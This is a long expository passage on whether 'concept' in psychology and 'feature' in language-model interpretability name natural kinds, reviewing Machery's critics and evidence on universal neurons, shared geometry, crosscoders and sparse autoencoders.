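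Machery replies that theories would still be separate even if prototypes and exemplars worked the same way. People find an inference from a cause to its effect stronger than the reverse, and similarity can't explain this if it is the same in both directions. That is a good reason to separate causal knowledge from prototypes and exemplars, but it doesn't settle whether theories are default knowledge. Blanchard points out that the best-known experiments on theories gave people as much time as they liked. When Smith and Sloman repeated one of them and asked for quick answers, the original result disappeared, so people in the original experiments may have been using background knowledge. In a later study, people did use causal knowledge about invented animals under time pressure, though they may only have been giving causal properties more weight in an ordinary judgement of similarity.

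The evidence for a division between causal knowledge and knowledge based on similarity is better than the evidence for three kinds of concept. Machery himself also reports an exception, which is that people appear to use prototypes, exemplars and theories in a single process when they combine concepts into a more complex one.

### One concept or several?

Hybridists about concepts accept that people have a prototype, exemplars and a theory of dogs, but say that these are parts of one concept. If they are right, Machery's argument fails at the third step. As Scarantino observes in his commentary, an elephant's heart and tusks have little in common, but biologists don't conclude from this that "elephant" fails to name a natural kind.

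Machery therefore needs a way to distinguish two concepts from two parts of one concept. He proposes two tests, and two pieces of knowledge belong to separate concepts if they fail either of them:

- *Connection.* Retrieving and using one piece of knowledge makes it easier to retrieve and use the other. If thinking of water as a transparent liquid doesn't help a person to recall that it is made of H2O, the person has two concepts of water.
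- *Coordination.* The two pieces of knowledge do not lead to conflicting judgements that the person regards as equally authoritative. If they do, the person has two concepts.

Two pieces of knowledge can conflict and still pass the coordination test. Many people associate grandmothers with grey hair and also know that a grandmother is the mother of a parent. When people meet a young-looking grandmother, the two conflict, but they let the definition override the association, so both can belong to the same concept.

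Machery and Seppälä looked for cases in which people make conflicting judgements and give up neither. They asked people about pairs of sentences such as "in a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "in a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20 and 80 per cent of participants accepted both sentences. Machery thinks people probably use a theory of tomatoes when they agree that tomatoes are a fruit, and a prototype when they agree that they are not. If people regard both answers as correct, the theory and the prototype fail the coordination test.

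This is thin evidence for such an important step. For some pairs, four out of five participants did not accept both sentences. The words "in a sense" also encourage people to look for an interpretation that makes each sentence true. Machery suspects that many people would accept the contradictory sentences even without those words, but concedes there is no clear evidence of this. In *Against hybrid theories of concepts*, Machery and Seppälä conclude only that their argument "tentatively supports" separate concepts over hybrids.

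Keil suggests another explanation in his commentary: people have one concept and weight its parts differently in different contexts. We would call a two-metre man tall among gymnasts and short among basketball players without concluding that we have two concepts of tallness. Machery replies that "tall" means the same thing in both cases and only the standard of comparison changes, whereas a word like "vegetable" expresses different concepts when people both agree and disagree that tomatoes are vegetables. But this reply assumes that "vegetable" expresses more than one concept, which is what the study was supposed to show.

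The coordination test may also be too strict. Gonnerman and Weinberg argue that it would break up even a set of exemplars, which Machery treats as a single concept. Someone who thinks first as an artist and then as a biologist may remember different cases and reach different answers. Machery suggests that the answer supported by more remembered cases might override the other, but admits that nobody has evidence for this. Scarantino would let parts of a concept work together in looser ways. For example, a person's theory might influence which properties become part of the prototype. Machery has a better answer to Scarantino, because what we know about animals in general influences what we learn about a new species, and we don't count those two bodies of knowledge as one concept.

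Several philosophers have developed detailed hybrid accounts. In *The big concepts paper*, Vicente and Martínez Manrique hold that a word gives access to a rich but integrated structure that may include a theory, a prototype and exemplars. In *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids*, Rice agrees with Machery that people have several concepts for the same category. But he holds that each concept typically links several kinds of information, and that context largely determines which concept a person uses.

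Löhr takes the idea of integration from Vicente and Martínez Manrique and uses it against Machery. He argues that how people categorise things depends on which knowledge becomes available at which moment, not on the type of knowledge they have. Someone who falsely believed that barking animals are cats would still classify dogs correctly if that belief never came to mind when they met a dog. Löhr therefore thinks that pieces of knowledge belong to one concept if they are functionally integrated, meaning that memory connects them so that the right ones become available in the right contexts. People who have said that tomatoes both are and aren't vegetables can usually resolve this by recognising that tomatoes are botanically fruit but that shops keep them with the vegetables. But reflection would not lead them to merge what they know about gold with what they know about water.

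Löhr's argument shows that the tomato study cannot settle the matter, because a conflict between quick answers may disappear on reflection. But Machery could reply that reflection might create the connection between a prototype and a theory rather than reveal one that was already there. Löhr himself allows that people may relate some pieces of knowledge only once they deliberate. Machery could also reply that even if everything a person knows about tomatoes forms one concept, concepts in general may not be a natural kind. Löhr acknowledges that hybrids might be too varied to be a natural kind, and he claims only that Machery has given no good reason to rule out that they are one. Gonnerman and Weinberg go a little further. They say that if concepts are hybrids, then the fact that most of them contain a prototype, exemplars and a theory but no definition is a discovery about concepts in general.

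### What do all concepts have in common?

Machery accepts that prototypes, exemplars and theories are all bodies of knowledge that people store in long-term memory and use in higher cognition. But psychologists use these shared properties to identify concepts in the first place, so none of them is a discovery. Psychologists want to find out what sort of information concepts contain, which processes use them and how people acquire them. If prototypes, exemplars and theories differ on all these points, concepts do not meet Boyd's conditions for a natural kind.

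Samuels and Ferreira apply the same conditions and reach the opposite conclusion. They list properties that Machery himself attributes to concepts, such as persisting in memory, coming to mind automatically and being internally coherent, and they say the workings of long-term memory are the common cause. Prototypes and theories could then be kinds within a larger kind, as gold and lead are both metals. They also say we should expect fewer generalisations about concepts than about metals, because psychology has fewer generalisations than chemistry. Machery answers that a natural kind must support many generalisations, and that many and few still differ even without a sharp line between them. The comparison with metals also supports Machery. Chemists have discovered many things that are true of metals in general, whereas most of the properties on Samuels and Ferreira's list come from Machery's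 definition of a concept or from his tests for what counts as a single concept.

Danks has proved that one can translate prototype, exemplar and causal theories of concepts into graphical models, which are networks whose links show how variables depend on one another. He concludes that the three might be special cases of one thing. Machery replies that a shared formalism is not enough to make a natural kind, because the standard models of predators and prey, nerve impulses and inflation all consist of differential equations, and nobody thinks they describe a single kind of process.

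Other critics accept that the three have little in common but deny that this is a reason to drop the word. Couchman, Boomer and colleagues, in *Carving nature at its joints using a knife called concepts* (2010), argue that all concepts serve the single goal of grouping things in the mind as they are grouped in the world. This goal is so important for survival that animals have several ways of achieving it. Couchman and colleagues compare concepts to a Swiss Army knife, one tool with many blades. They also cite findings that large categories whose members resemble one another encourage people to form prototypes, while small ones with little resemblance encourage them to memorise individual cases.

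This reply explains why it makes sense to study prototypes, exemplars and theories together, and why a creature might have all of them. It gives less reason to think that findings about one apply to another, since the findings about when people use each depend on the differences between them. Machery can also say that sharing a goal doesn't make things a kind, as he does in answer to Tania Lombrozo's suggestion that concepts are unified by their use in explanation. For example, ribosomes and transfer RNA both help cells make proteins, but biologists don't treat them as one kind.

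Weiskopf, in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, makes a stronger case for concepts as a functional kind. He is a pluralist who accepts prototypes, exemplars, causal models and several other types of concept, but he thinks that together they do something that needs explaining. They let creatures think about things they are not currently perceiving, bring together information from different subjects, and combine ideas without limit. Behaviourists tried to explain human thought without anything like concepts and failed, so Weiskopf regards it as a discovery that people have a separate system for these abilities. In his view, a category is a kind if models that include it explain more than models that leave it out.

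Machery agrees that concepts are a functional kind, since his own definition is functional, but he says this isn't enough to justify keeping the term, because only some functional categories are useful to science. A defender of the term has to show either that many generalisations hold for all concepts or that the category is useful in some other way and does no harm. Machery also doubts that unlimited combination is a good test of whether something is a concept. If some prototypes could combine with only a few others but otherwise worked like the rest, it would be arbitrary to deny that they were concepts. He thinks psychologists who compare species would learn more by asking which animals have prototypes, or something like theories, than by asking which have concepts.

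Machery's reply is less effective against Weiskopf's claim about explanation. To explain what a creature can do with prototypes and theories, Weiskopf doesn't need them to be alike internally. But explaining those abilities doesn't show that findings about one type of concept apply to another, which is what Machery is looking for.

### What scientific eliminativism asks psychologists to do

Machery accepts that "concept" picks out a class of entities, but he argues that the class is not useful to scientists. He is easy to misread as saying that there are no concepts. *Review of Machery, ‘Doing Without Concepts’*, posted on an internet forum, opens by saying that he "argues in all seriousness that concepts do not exist", though the reviewer goes on to quote a passage from the book in which he says that the word does pick out a class. His argument differs from those of older eliminativists,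 some of whom argued that there are no beliefs because nothing meets the definition of a belief. Those arguments depend on disputed theories about what words refer to, which Machery wants to avoid.

Machery's proposal is also limited to psychology. Philosophers often use "concept" for whatever enables a person to have beliefs or desires about a thing. He thinks this is a different subject, which his argument does not cover. He is not asking people to stop using the word in everyday life either.

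He proposes that if a scientific term doesn't pick out a natural kind, scientists should presume in favour of dropping it, and keep it only if the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks. For "concept", the main benefit is convenience. The drawback is that the word encourages psychologists to look for properties that all concepts share, or for one theory that explains everything about them. If the heterogeneity hypothesis is right, that work is wasted. Using words such as "prototype" and "theory" instead would direct attention to neglected questions, such as when people use each one and what happens when they conflict. When researchers need a general term, they can say "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition".

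Weiskopf objects that the replacement terms can't express every distinction psychologists need. Psychologists also speak of perceptual prototypes, which the visual system may create and store. These differ from conceptual prototypes, which can combine freely with other concepts and represent things that nobody perceives. If "prototype" were the only word available, psychologists couldn't state this difference. Machery can answer that they could speak of prototypes used in higher cognition, but that restates his definition of a concept, so the category would survive even if the term did not. Strohminger and Moore make much the same complaint about his longer phrase. Weiskopf's example therefore shows that psychologists need some way to distinguish concepts from other representations, but not that concepts are alike.

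Another worry is that Machery's argument might also count against his own categories, such as prototypes and theories. Dove cites evidence that people store conceptual knowledge in several formats, some perceptual and some not. For example, some patients with brain damage have trouble only with words for things that are easy to picture, and others only with words for things that are hard to picture. If prototypes and theories come in both formats, psychologists might have to drop those terms too, by Machery's reasoning. Machery is not convinced that any concepts are perceptual in format, because people may use mental images only in particular situations and not by default. He needs this answer to defend his categories, because he divides concepts by the knowledge they contain and the processes that use them, not by format.

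Margolis and Laurence raise the same problem for other terms. If a term must support many generalisations, they say, psychologists would have to give up "representation" and "module", and scientists elsewhere might lose "cell" and "vertebrate". Machery replies that failing to name a natural kind is never enough reason by itself to drop a term, because it also matters how much harm the term does. "Representation" does little harm because psychologists don't try to build a general theory of representations, but they have spent decades trying to build one of concepts.

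Machery's evidence is weakest for his historical claim that the word "concept" has held psychologists back. Strohminger and Moore observe that his own book describes a flourishing field, in which competition between the camps he considers misguided produced many of the experiments he relies on. They add that splitting a category can also mislead. Psychologists long separated short-term from long-term memory, but a later review concluded that the division was artificial because the same mechanisms serve both. Machery concedes that his claim about harm is "partly speculative", but he still expects that psychologists would do much more work on how prototypes, exemplars and theories interact if they stopped trying to explain concepts in general.

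## Do layers and separately trained models share features?

Machery's argument about "concept" relied on experiments in which people's prototypes, exemplars and theories of the same thing behaved differently. A similar argument about "feature" needs evidence about vehicles that carry the same content. Several of a language model's dozens of layers may carry the content that a text is French, and separately trained models all have to distinguish French from English. If the vehicles for French are alike in most of these layers and models, "the feature for French text" could name a natural kind with members in many networks.

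Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features. If it holds, researchers might one day compile something like a periodic table of network parts and consult it for each new model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) takes this hope from earlier work. If universality does not hold, researchers have to study every model from scratch.

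Two networks could share individual features, such as a direction that tracks French. They could also share an overall geometry, meaning how close together or far apart they place different inputs.

### Comparing networks with different coordinates

We can't compare two networks neuron by neuron. Training starts from random weights, so the first neuron in one network need not correspond to the first neuron in another, and the layers may differ in size.

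Suppose network A has a layer of two neurons, one active on French and the other on poetry. Network B is a copy of A with its activations rotated by about 53 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

| Text | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| English news report | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French news report | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| English poem | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| French poem | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |

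The distances between texts are the same in both networks. The two French texts, for example, are 5 apart in A. In B they differ by 4 on one neuron and 3 on the other, so they are also √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart. But every direction is rotated. A's direction for French is (1, 0), which gives 0, 5, 0 and 5 for the four texts in A. Applied to B, it gives 0, 3, −4 and −1, so the French poem scores lower than the English news report. B's direction for French is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 0, 5, 0 and 5 again.

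Researchers have three main ways of measuring whether networks like these are the same.

- *Correlation of activations.* They run the same texts through both networks and look for pairs of units whose activity rises and falls together. On the four texts above, A's French neuron has a correlation of 0.6 with B's first neuron and 0.8 with its second. It has no perfect match, even though B contains all the same information.
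- *Matching up to a rotation.* They look for the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other, which here gives a perfect match. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and a variant called SVCCA are more permissive, because they also ignore stretching. Other measures need no alignment. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two networks' lists of distances between inputs, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares their tables of similarities. Rotation changes neither.
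- *Nearest-neighbour overlap.* For each input, they list the k closest inputs in each network and calculate what share of the two lists is the same. If the networks agree on three of a text's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap for that text is 0.3. The actual distances don't matter.

Each measure ignores different kinds of differences. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess a claim of convergence until its supporters say what they are comparing and which differences they ignore. If they ignore too many, the claim becomes trivial. For example, when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs in the test, a linear map can usually turn its activations into those of any other network. If they ignore too few, the claim is almost certainly false, because absolute distances will differ between networks of different sizes.

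Even if two networks' geometries matched perfectly, we would not know which directions are features. The distances in the table would be the same whether A's later layers read French and poetry separately or read only a mixture of the two. Networks can also have the same features but different geometries. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks represented five properties in two dimensions by arranging them in a pentagon. Two such networks could arrange the same five properties in different orders, so that French interfered with poetry in one and with Python code in the other.

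### Neurons and latents that recur

Gurnee and colleagues tested universality for single neurons under favourable conditions, using five versions of GPT-2 medium, an older language model. The versions had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated with it best over 100 million tokens. They averaged the four correlations and subtracted a baseline, obtained by replacing the other versions' neurons with random mixtures of neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the result was above 0.5.

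Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed. The figure was similar for a small Pythia model and about 4 per cent for GPT-2 small. The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues say, but universal neurons are also unusual in other ways. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, whereas the activity of other neurons looks more like a bell curve. Universal neurons also usually have a clear interpretation, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. Nobody selected them for these properties, so this is the kind of discovery Boyd's account of natural kinds requires, although it covers only a small share of neurons.

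*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in the deeper layers, and more than 80 per cent of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Deleting them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

The low percentages are weak evidence against universality for features in general. Network B has a direction for French even though it has no neuron for it. If most features are directions spread over many neurons, few neurons should match even when the features do. A better test compares SAE latents. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this for eight pairs of models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They expected individual latents to differ but thought the latents' directions might still be arranged similarly.

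They first paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activity correlated best with its own on the same tokens. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation and spaces, pairs whose latents had no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs. Finally, they compared the geometry of the two sets of directions.

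For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired latents. The RSA score was only 0.195, but still far above the random score of 0.0004. SVCCA ignores stretching and RSA does not, so the two sets of directions match much better if one can be stretched to fit the other. Groups of latents with related meanings often scored high. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Latents for countries scored 0.72 in the Pythia models but only 0.39 in two Gemma models, which was not significantly better than shuffling.

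These results cover the fifth of the latents that already had a recognisable partner, in closely related models that used the same tokens. We don't know whether the models lack shared features for the other four fifths or whether the SAEs divided the same activity differently, as SAEs trained on a single layer of one model also do. Lan and colleagues also found that good matches between individual latents did not guarantee a similar arrangement. Some sets of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

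### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a bolder claim about geometry, which they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They propose that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for the captions overlapped with a vision model's nearest neighbours for the pictures.

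In 2026 several groups re-examined this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more alike by chance. With a fixed number of inputs, the CKA score of two unrelated networks rises with the number of neurons. Researchers also usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the best score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

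Before the correction, CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, a weaker claim that they name after Aristotle.

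Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even the claim about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap was stable. This suggests that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but not on the details. The upward trend also does not continue in recent language models when capability is measured by reasoning tests.

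Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so this result probably doesn't just reflect a failure of nearest-neighbour overlap at that size. In another test, six language models from several families processed the same descriptions of photographs. Their rankings of the distances between photographs in the same category, such as one breed of dog, had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so language models agree closely even on fine distinctions. These results fit a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, cited by Koepke and colleagues, which found that agreement depends partly on how much information the two kinds of data share.

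The dispute about distances is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because their local measure looked only at which inputs are neighbours, while their global ones also used distances. You, Jang and colleagues built a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each network, then checks which links the two networks share. Agreement on this measure also rose with capability, but it weakened when the links' lengths also had to match.

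Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, find weaknesses in both studies. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88 per cent of the links the networks shared. The new measure is therefore mostly the old one with k set to 1. Shi and colleagues also show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in CKA. So we can be fairly confident that capable networks share coarse neighbourhoods, but we don't know whether they are converging on a whole geometry.

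A high CKA score also doesn't show that two networks learned the same thing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Shuffling the inputs would not correct for this, because untrained networks of similar design do respond similarly to the same text. The paper concludes that the similarity between trained models is a remnant of their shared design and data. The numbers don't establish this, since training could have replaced one kind of similarity with another, but they do show that comparisons need untrained networks as a control.

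*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a different problem: two networks can group the same inputs together without representing the same content. One might group French texts by their vocabulary and another by their accent marks. To tell whether the content is the same, researchers would have to look at how each network uses the grouping in its tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but also says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

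### One argument in prose, code and mathematics

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, looked for the same sort of convergence within language models. They wrote each of 18 patterns of reasoning, such as modus ponens ("if it rains the ground is wet; it rains; so the ground is wet"), in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. For each of five models, they averaged each pattern's activations across all six forms, then found the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most.

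Yuan and Su then ran the model on one version of a pattern and replaced the part of the activation that lay along these ten directions with the corresponding part from another version. Between 90 and 96 per cent of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. That figure means little on its own, because the models have between 1,600 and 4,096 dimensions and changing ten of them seldom matters much. With ten random directions, about 99 per cent of the tokens stayed the same. A more informative comparison is with the ten directions along which activations vary most overall, for which the figure was only 60 to 74 per cent. Yuan and Su's directions therefore do seem unusually interchangeable between ways of writing, but the exact figures are doubtful because for all five models the reported average lies outside its own 95 per cent confidence interval.

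Yuan and Su also report that these directions match across models, with average CCA scores of at least 0.79. Some of this agreement follows from their method, because they chose the directions in every model to separate the same 18 patterns. Eighteen averages can differ along at most 17 dimensions, so any two sets of ten of those dimensions must share at least three.

Yuan and Su's results about differences are easier to interpret. The models grouped the texts mainly by how they were written, and only weakly by pattern of reasoning. When Yuan and Su replaced the whole activation for a mathematical version with the one for English prose, the model kept 65 to 73 per cent of its most likely tokens. When they did the same with Python code, it kept only 16 to 22 per cent. Even in one layer of one model, the vehicle for a piece of reasoning may therefore depend on whether the text is prose or code.

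### Natural abstractions and shared data

If networks do converge, we would like to know why. The most ambitious answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, who set it out in a series of online posts from about 2020. It has three parts:

1. Most of the details of a physical system make no difference far away from it, so a short summary contains everything that matters at a distance. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough for most purposes.
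2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought.
3. A wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth and David Lorell later made this more precise with the idea of a natural latent (unrelated to the latents of an SAE). Suppose someone tosses a biased coin a thousand times. The coin's bias has two properties. Once we know it, seeing some of the tosses doesn't help us predict the others, and we can still estimate it well if we leave out any one toss. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two agents make the same predictions about the tosses, and each uses a summary with both properties, then each summary approximately determines the other. The agents need not have the same design or know anything about each other.

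The language of a book comes close to having the second property, since a reader can recognise French with any one page missing. It lacks the first, because the pages also share a subject and a style. Still, the theorem suggests that very different networks might all represent whether a text is French because of the text itself rather than the details of the network.

The usual objection is that networks agree because they learn from the same data. Most large language models train on overlapping sets of web pages, and vision models train on photographs from the same web. Koepke and colleagues found broad agreement between images and captions, which they say is to be expected from overlapping internet data. People decide what to photograph and which details to put in a caption, so two networks could agree because both have learned what people pay attention to.

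Wentworth could reply that the data have a structure because the world does, and that people pay attention to certain things because they are natural abstractions. The two explanations are then hard to separate with the usual models. To separate them, experiments would have to compare networks that learned about the same part of the world from sources with no human selection in common. Comparing artificial networks with animal brains comes close to this, since animals do not learn to see from the internet. Gurnee and colleagues note that some features of artificial vision networks also occur in biological ones. But the best-known examples are simple visual patterns, such as edges and curves, which almost any visual system would need. They don't show whether features for French text or modus ponens would also be shared.

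Even if Wentworth is right, his hypothesis concerns contents. Two summaries can determine each other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do, and still have completely different vehicles. One network could give each language a direction and another could arrange the languages in a circle, and each arrangement would determine the other. Natural abstractions might therefore explain why every model has a vehicle for French, but they wouldn't give us reason to expect those vehicles to behave alike when researchers intervene on them.

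### Following a feature through the layers

Comparing layers of a single model avoids some of these problems, since the training data are the same. A separate SAE for each layer, however, gives researchers a separate list of latents, and they then have to work out which ones correspond. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed the crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. If a¹, a² and so on are the activations at different layers for the same token, it computes the strengths of its latents as

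f = g(W¹a¹ + W²a² + … + c),

which differs from the formula for an ordinary SAE mainly in that each layer has its own table of weights W. It then rebuilds each layer from the same strengths f, but with a different set of directions for each layer. A latent therefore has a single strength and as many directions as there are layers.

The method is designed to count vehicles in two layers as the same feature, and assign them to one latent, if they are active on the same inputs, whatever their directions. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues counted them as the same feature only if they had the same direction, so it could not have found a feature whose direction changed between layers.

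Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. It reconstructed the activations better than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, which suggests that a lot of structure is repeated across layers. Most latents were strongest in one layer and faded before and after it, many of them gradually. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would produce, but still drifted a good deal, even between layers where the latent remained strong. A few latents persisted through the whole model while their directions changed quickly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the MLPs, the blocks that contain the neurons, pass on many features with the same content but in a different direction.

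According to *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026), some studies that match the latents of separate SAEs found latents with nearly identical directions across many consecutive layers. This finding and the previous one can both be true, because a direction that turns slightly at each layer looks almost the same in the next layer but quite different ten layers later.

Other features appear only part of the way through. When Lindsey and colleagues compared the activations before and after an MLP, the latents fell into three distinct groups: present only before, present in both, and present only after. The new ones were often more general. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and got its strongest inputs from latents that each responded to one of those words. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on three models of different sizes.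 The models tended to share features in their early layers and in their late layers, but the smallest model had a different set of features in its middle layers from the larger two. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of a model during training to find out when features first emerge.

Some apparent findings of shared features come from the crosscoder. Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight layers of four models. A latent's directions had almost the same length in all eight layers, which seemed to show that its feature was present in all of them. But when they set the activations of one layer at a time to zero, a latent's strength typically depended on only about two layers. Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure of the crosscoder. They added a penalty for relying on a single layer, which roughly doubled the number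 of layers a latent depended on. The latents also tracked recognisable things, such as US states, more often.

The experiment shows that the lengths of a latent's directions are not a reliable guide to where the latent gets its information. It does not show that the original features were confined to two layers. If a feature persists through all eight, a crosscoder needs to read it from only one layer to rebuild it in the rest. Nor do the new design's broader latents show that features are naturally spread out, since the training encouraged the latents to be broad.

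Comparisons between models have produced similar artefacts. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The two models shared nearly all the latents, and almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions. Between four and five thousand latents seemed to be exclusive to each model, and Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret most of these. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents tend to be polysemantic and active on many inputs. Demou and colleagues cite work that traced some exclusive latents to the crosscoder's lack of constraints. One likely cause is the training penalty, which adds up the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models. A crosscoder can reduce that total by shrinking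 a short direction to zero, which makes a feature that one model uses only weakly look absent from that model.

The agreement on the other latents is more convincing, but we should expect it. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models have largely the same coordinates. Separately trained models do not have this common starting point.

### Individual features or overall geometry?

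There is better evidence for shared geometry than for shared individual features, at least among language models. Six language models had almost identical rankings of which descriptions are more alike, whereas only about 1 neuron in 80 and perhaps 1 latent in 5 had a good match in another model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each neuron or latent has to match on its own, while a measure of geometry can be high even if the networks divide the space up differently. Language and vision models share only coarse geometry.

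Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found the same pattern inside single models. They studied hierarchies of places (Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia), people (Lionel Messi, soccer player, athlete), organisms and other domains. In all four models they tested, different domains tended to occupy different sets of directions, but the hierarchy had much the same structure across domains. A researcher who had learned the directions for places could not simply reuse them for people, although knowing the structure would help.

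The direction that represents French is different in every model or layer, but this is only a difference in coordinates, so it supports eliminativism less than it may seem to. Networks A and B differ in this way, and once a researcher had worked out the rotation between them, every experiment on one would give the same result on the other. The vehicles would differ in kind only if they differed in a way that no rotation can remove, for example if one model used a direction and another used a circle.

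A shared geometry also gives little support to defenders of the term "feature", because distances between inputs don't single out any directions as the features. Defenders need particular features that recur, and there are some: the neurons for commas and medical text, and the emotion latents in the Pythia models. These support the view that a few particular features are natural kinds, but they don't show that features in general form one. In some cases, a shape recurs. Lan and colleagues cite work that found latents for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Someone studying the months in a fourth model would learn more from knowing about the circle than from knowing that the other three have features for months.

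## Do different methods find the same features in one model?

Researchers might find different features in separately trained models for several reasons, including that the models have different coordinates and often different training data. But if two methods find different features in the same layer of one model, either a method is faulty or the layer has no single correct set of features.

An invented layer with two neurons shows how easily methods can disagree. Both neurons always have the same value t, which is higher the more French a text contains. The activation (t, t) is (5, 5) for a French news report and (0, 0) for an English one. The next layer reads only the first number. Three researchers each look for a direction that tracks French, add one unit of it to the activation, and measure how much the next layer's input changes.

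| Method | Direction | Reading for (t, t) | Change in the next layer's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the first neuron | (1, 0) | t | 1 |
| Probe on the second neuron | (0, 1) | t | 0 |
| Difference of class means | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41t | 0.71 |

The difference of class means is the average French activation minus the average English one, which is (5, 5), or (0.71, 0.71) after scaling to length 1.

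Both probes track French perfectly, although their directions are at right angles. A researcher who steers along (1, 0) will conclude that the model uses this information, but one who steers along (0, 1) will conclude that it doesn't. The direction (0.71, −0.71) gives 0 for every text, so it can't be used to detect French, but adding it changes the next layer's input by 0.71, as much as adding the difference of means does.

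More texts would not help the researchers choose between the two probes, because the two neurons' activations never differ. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The intervention in the example separates (1, 0) from (0, 1), as the magnet separates the filings. But someone could still reasonably call either (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71) the feature for French, because the next layer reads along the first direction and the activations vary along the second.

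### What sparse autoencoders optimise

Because SAEs use no labels, the latents they learn depend on the training objective. For an activation x, an SAE with m latents computes their strengths f₁ to fₘ and uses them to build an approximation x̂. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the latents, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to reduce that total. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers fix each latent's direction at length 1 because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by lengthening the directions and lowering the strengths. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, has no penalty. It keeps the k strongest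 latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

Neither version accounts for what later layers do. On the two-neuron layer, an SAE would need only one latent, with the direction (0.71, 0.71), to reconstruct every activation. That direction would match the difference of means, and nothing in the SAE's training would show that the second neuron has no effect.

### Changing only the random seed

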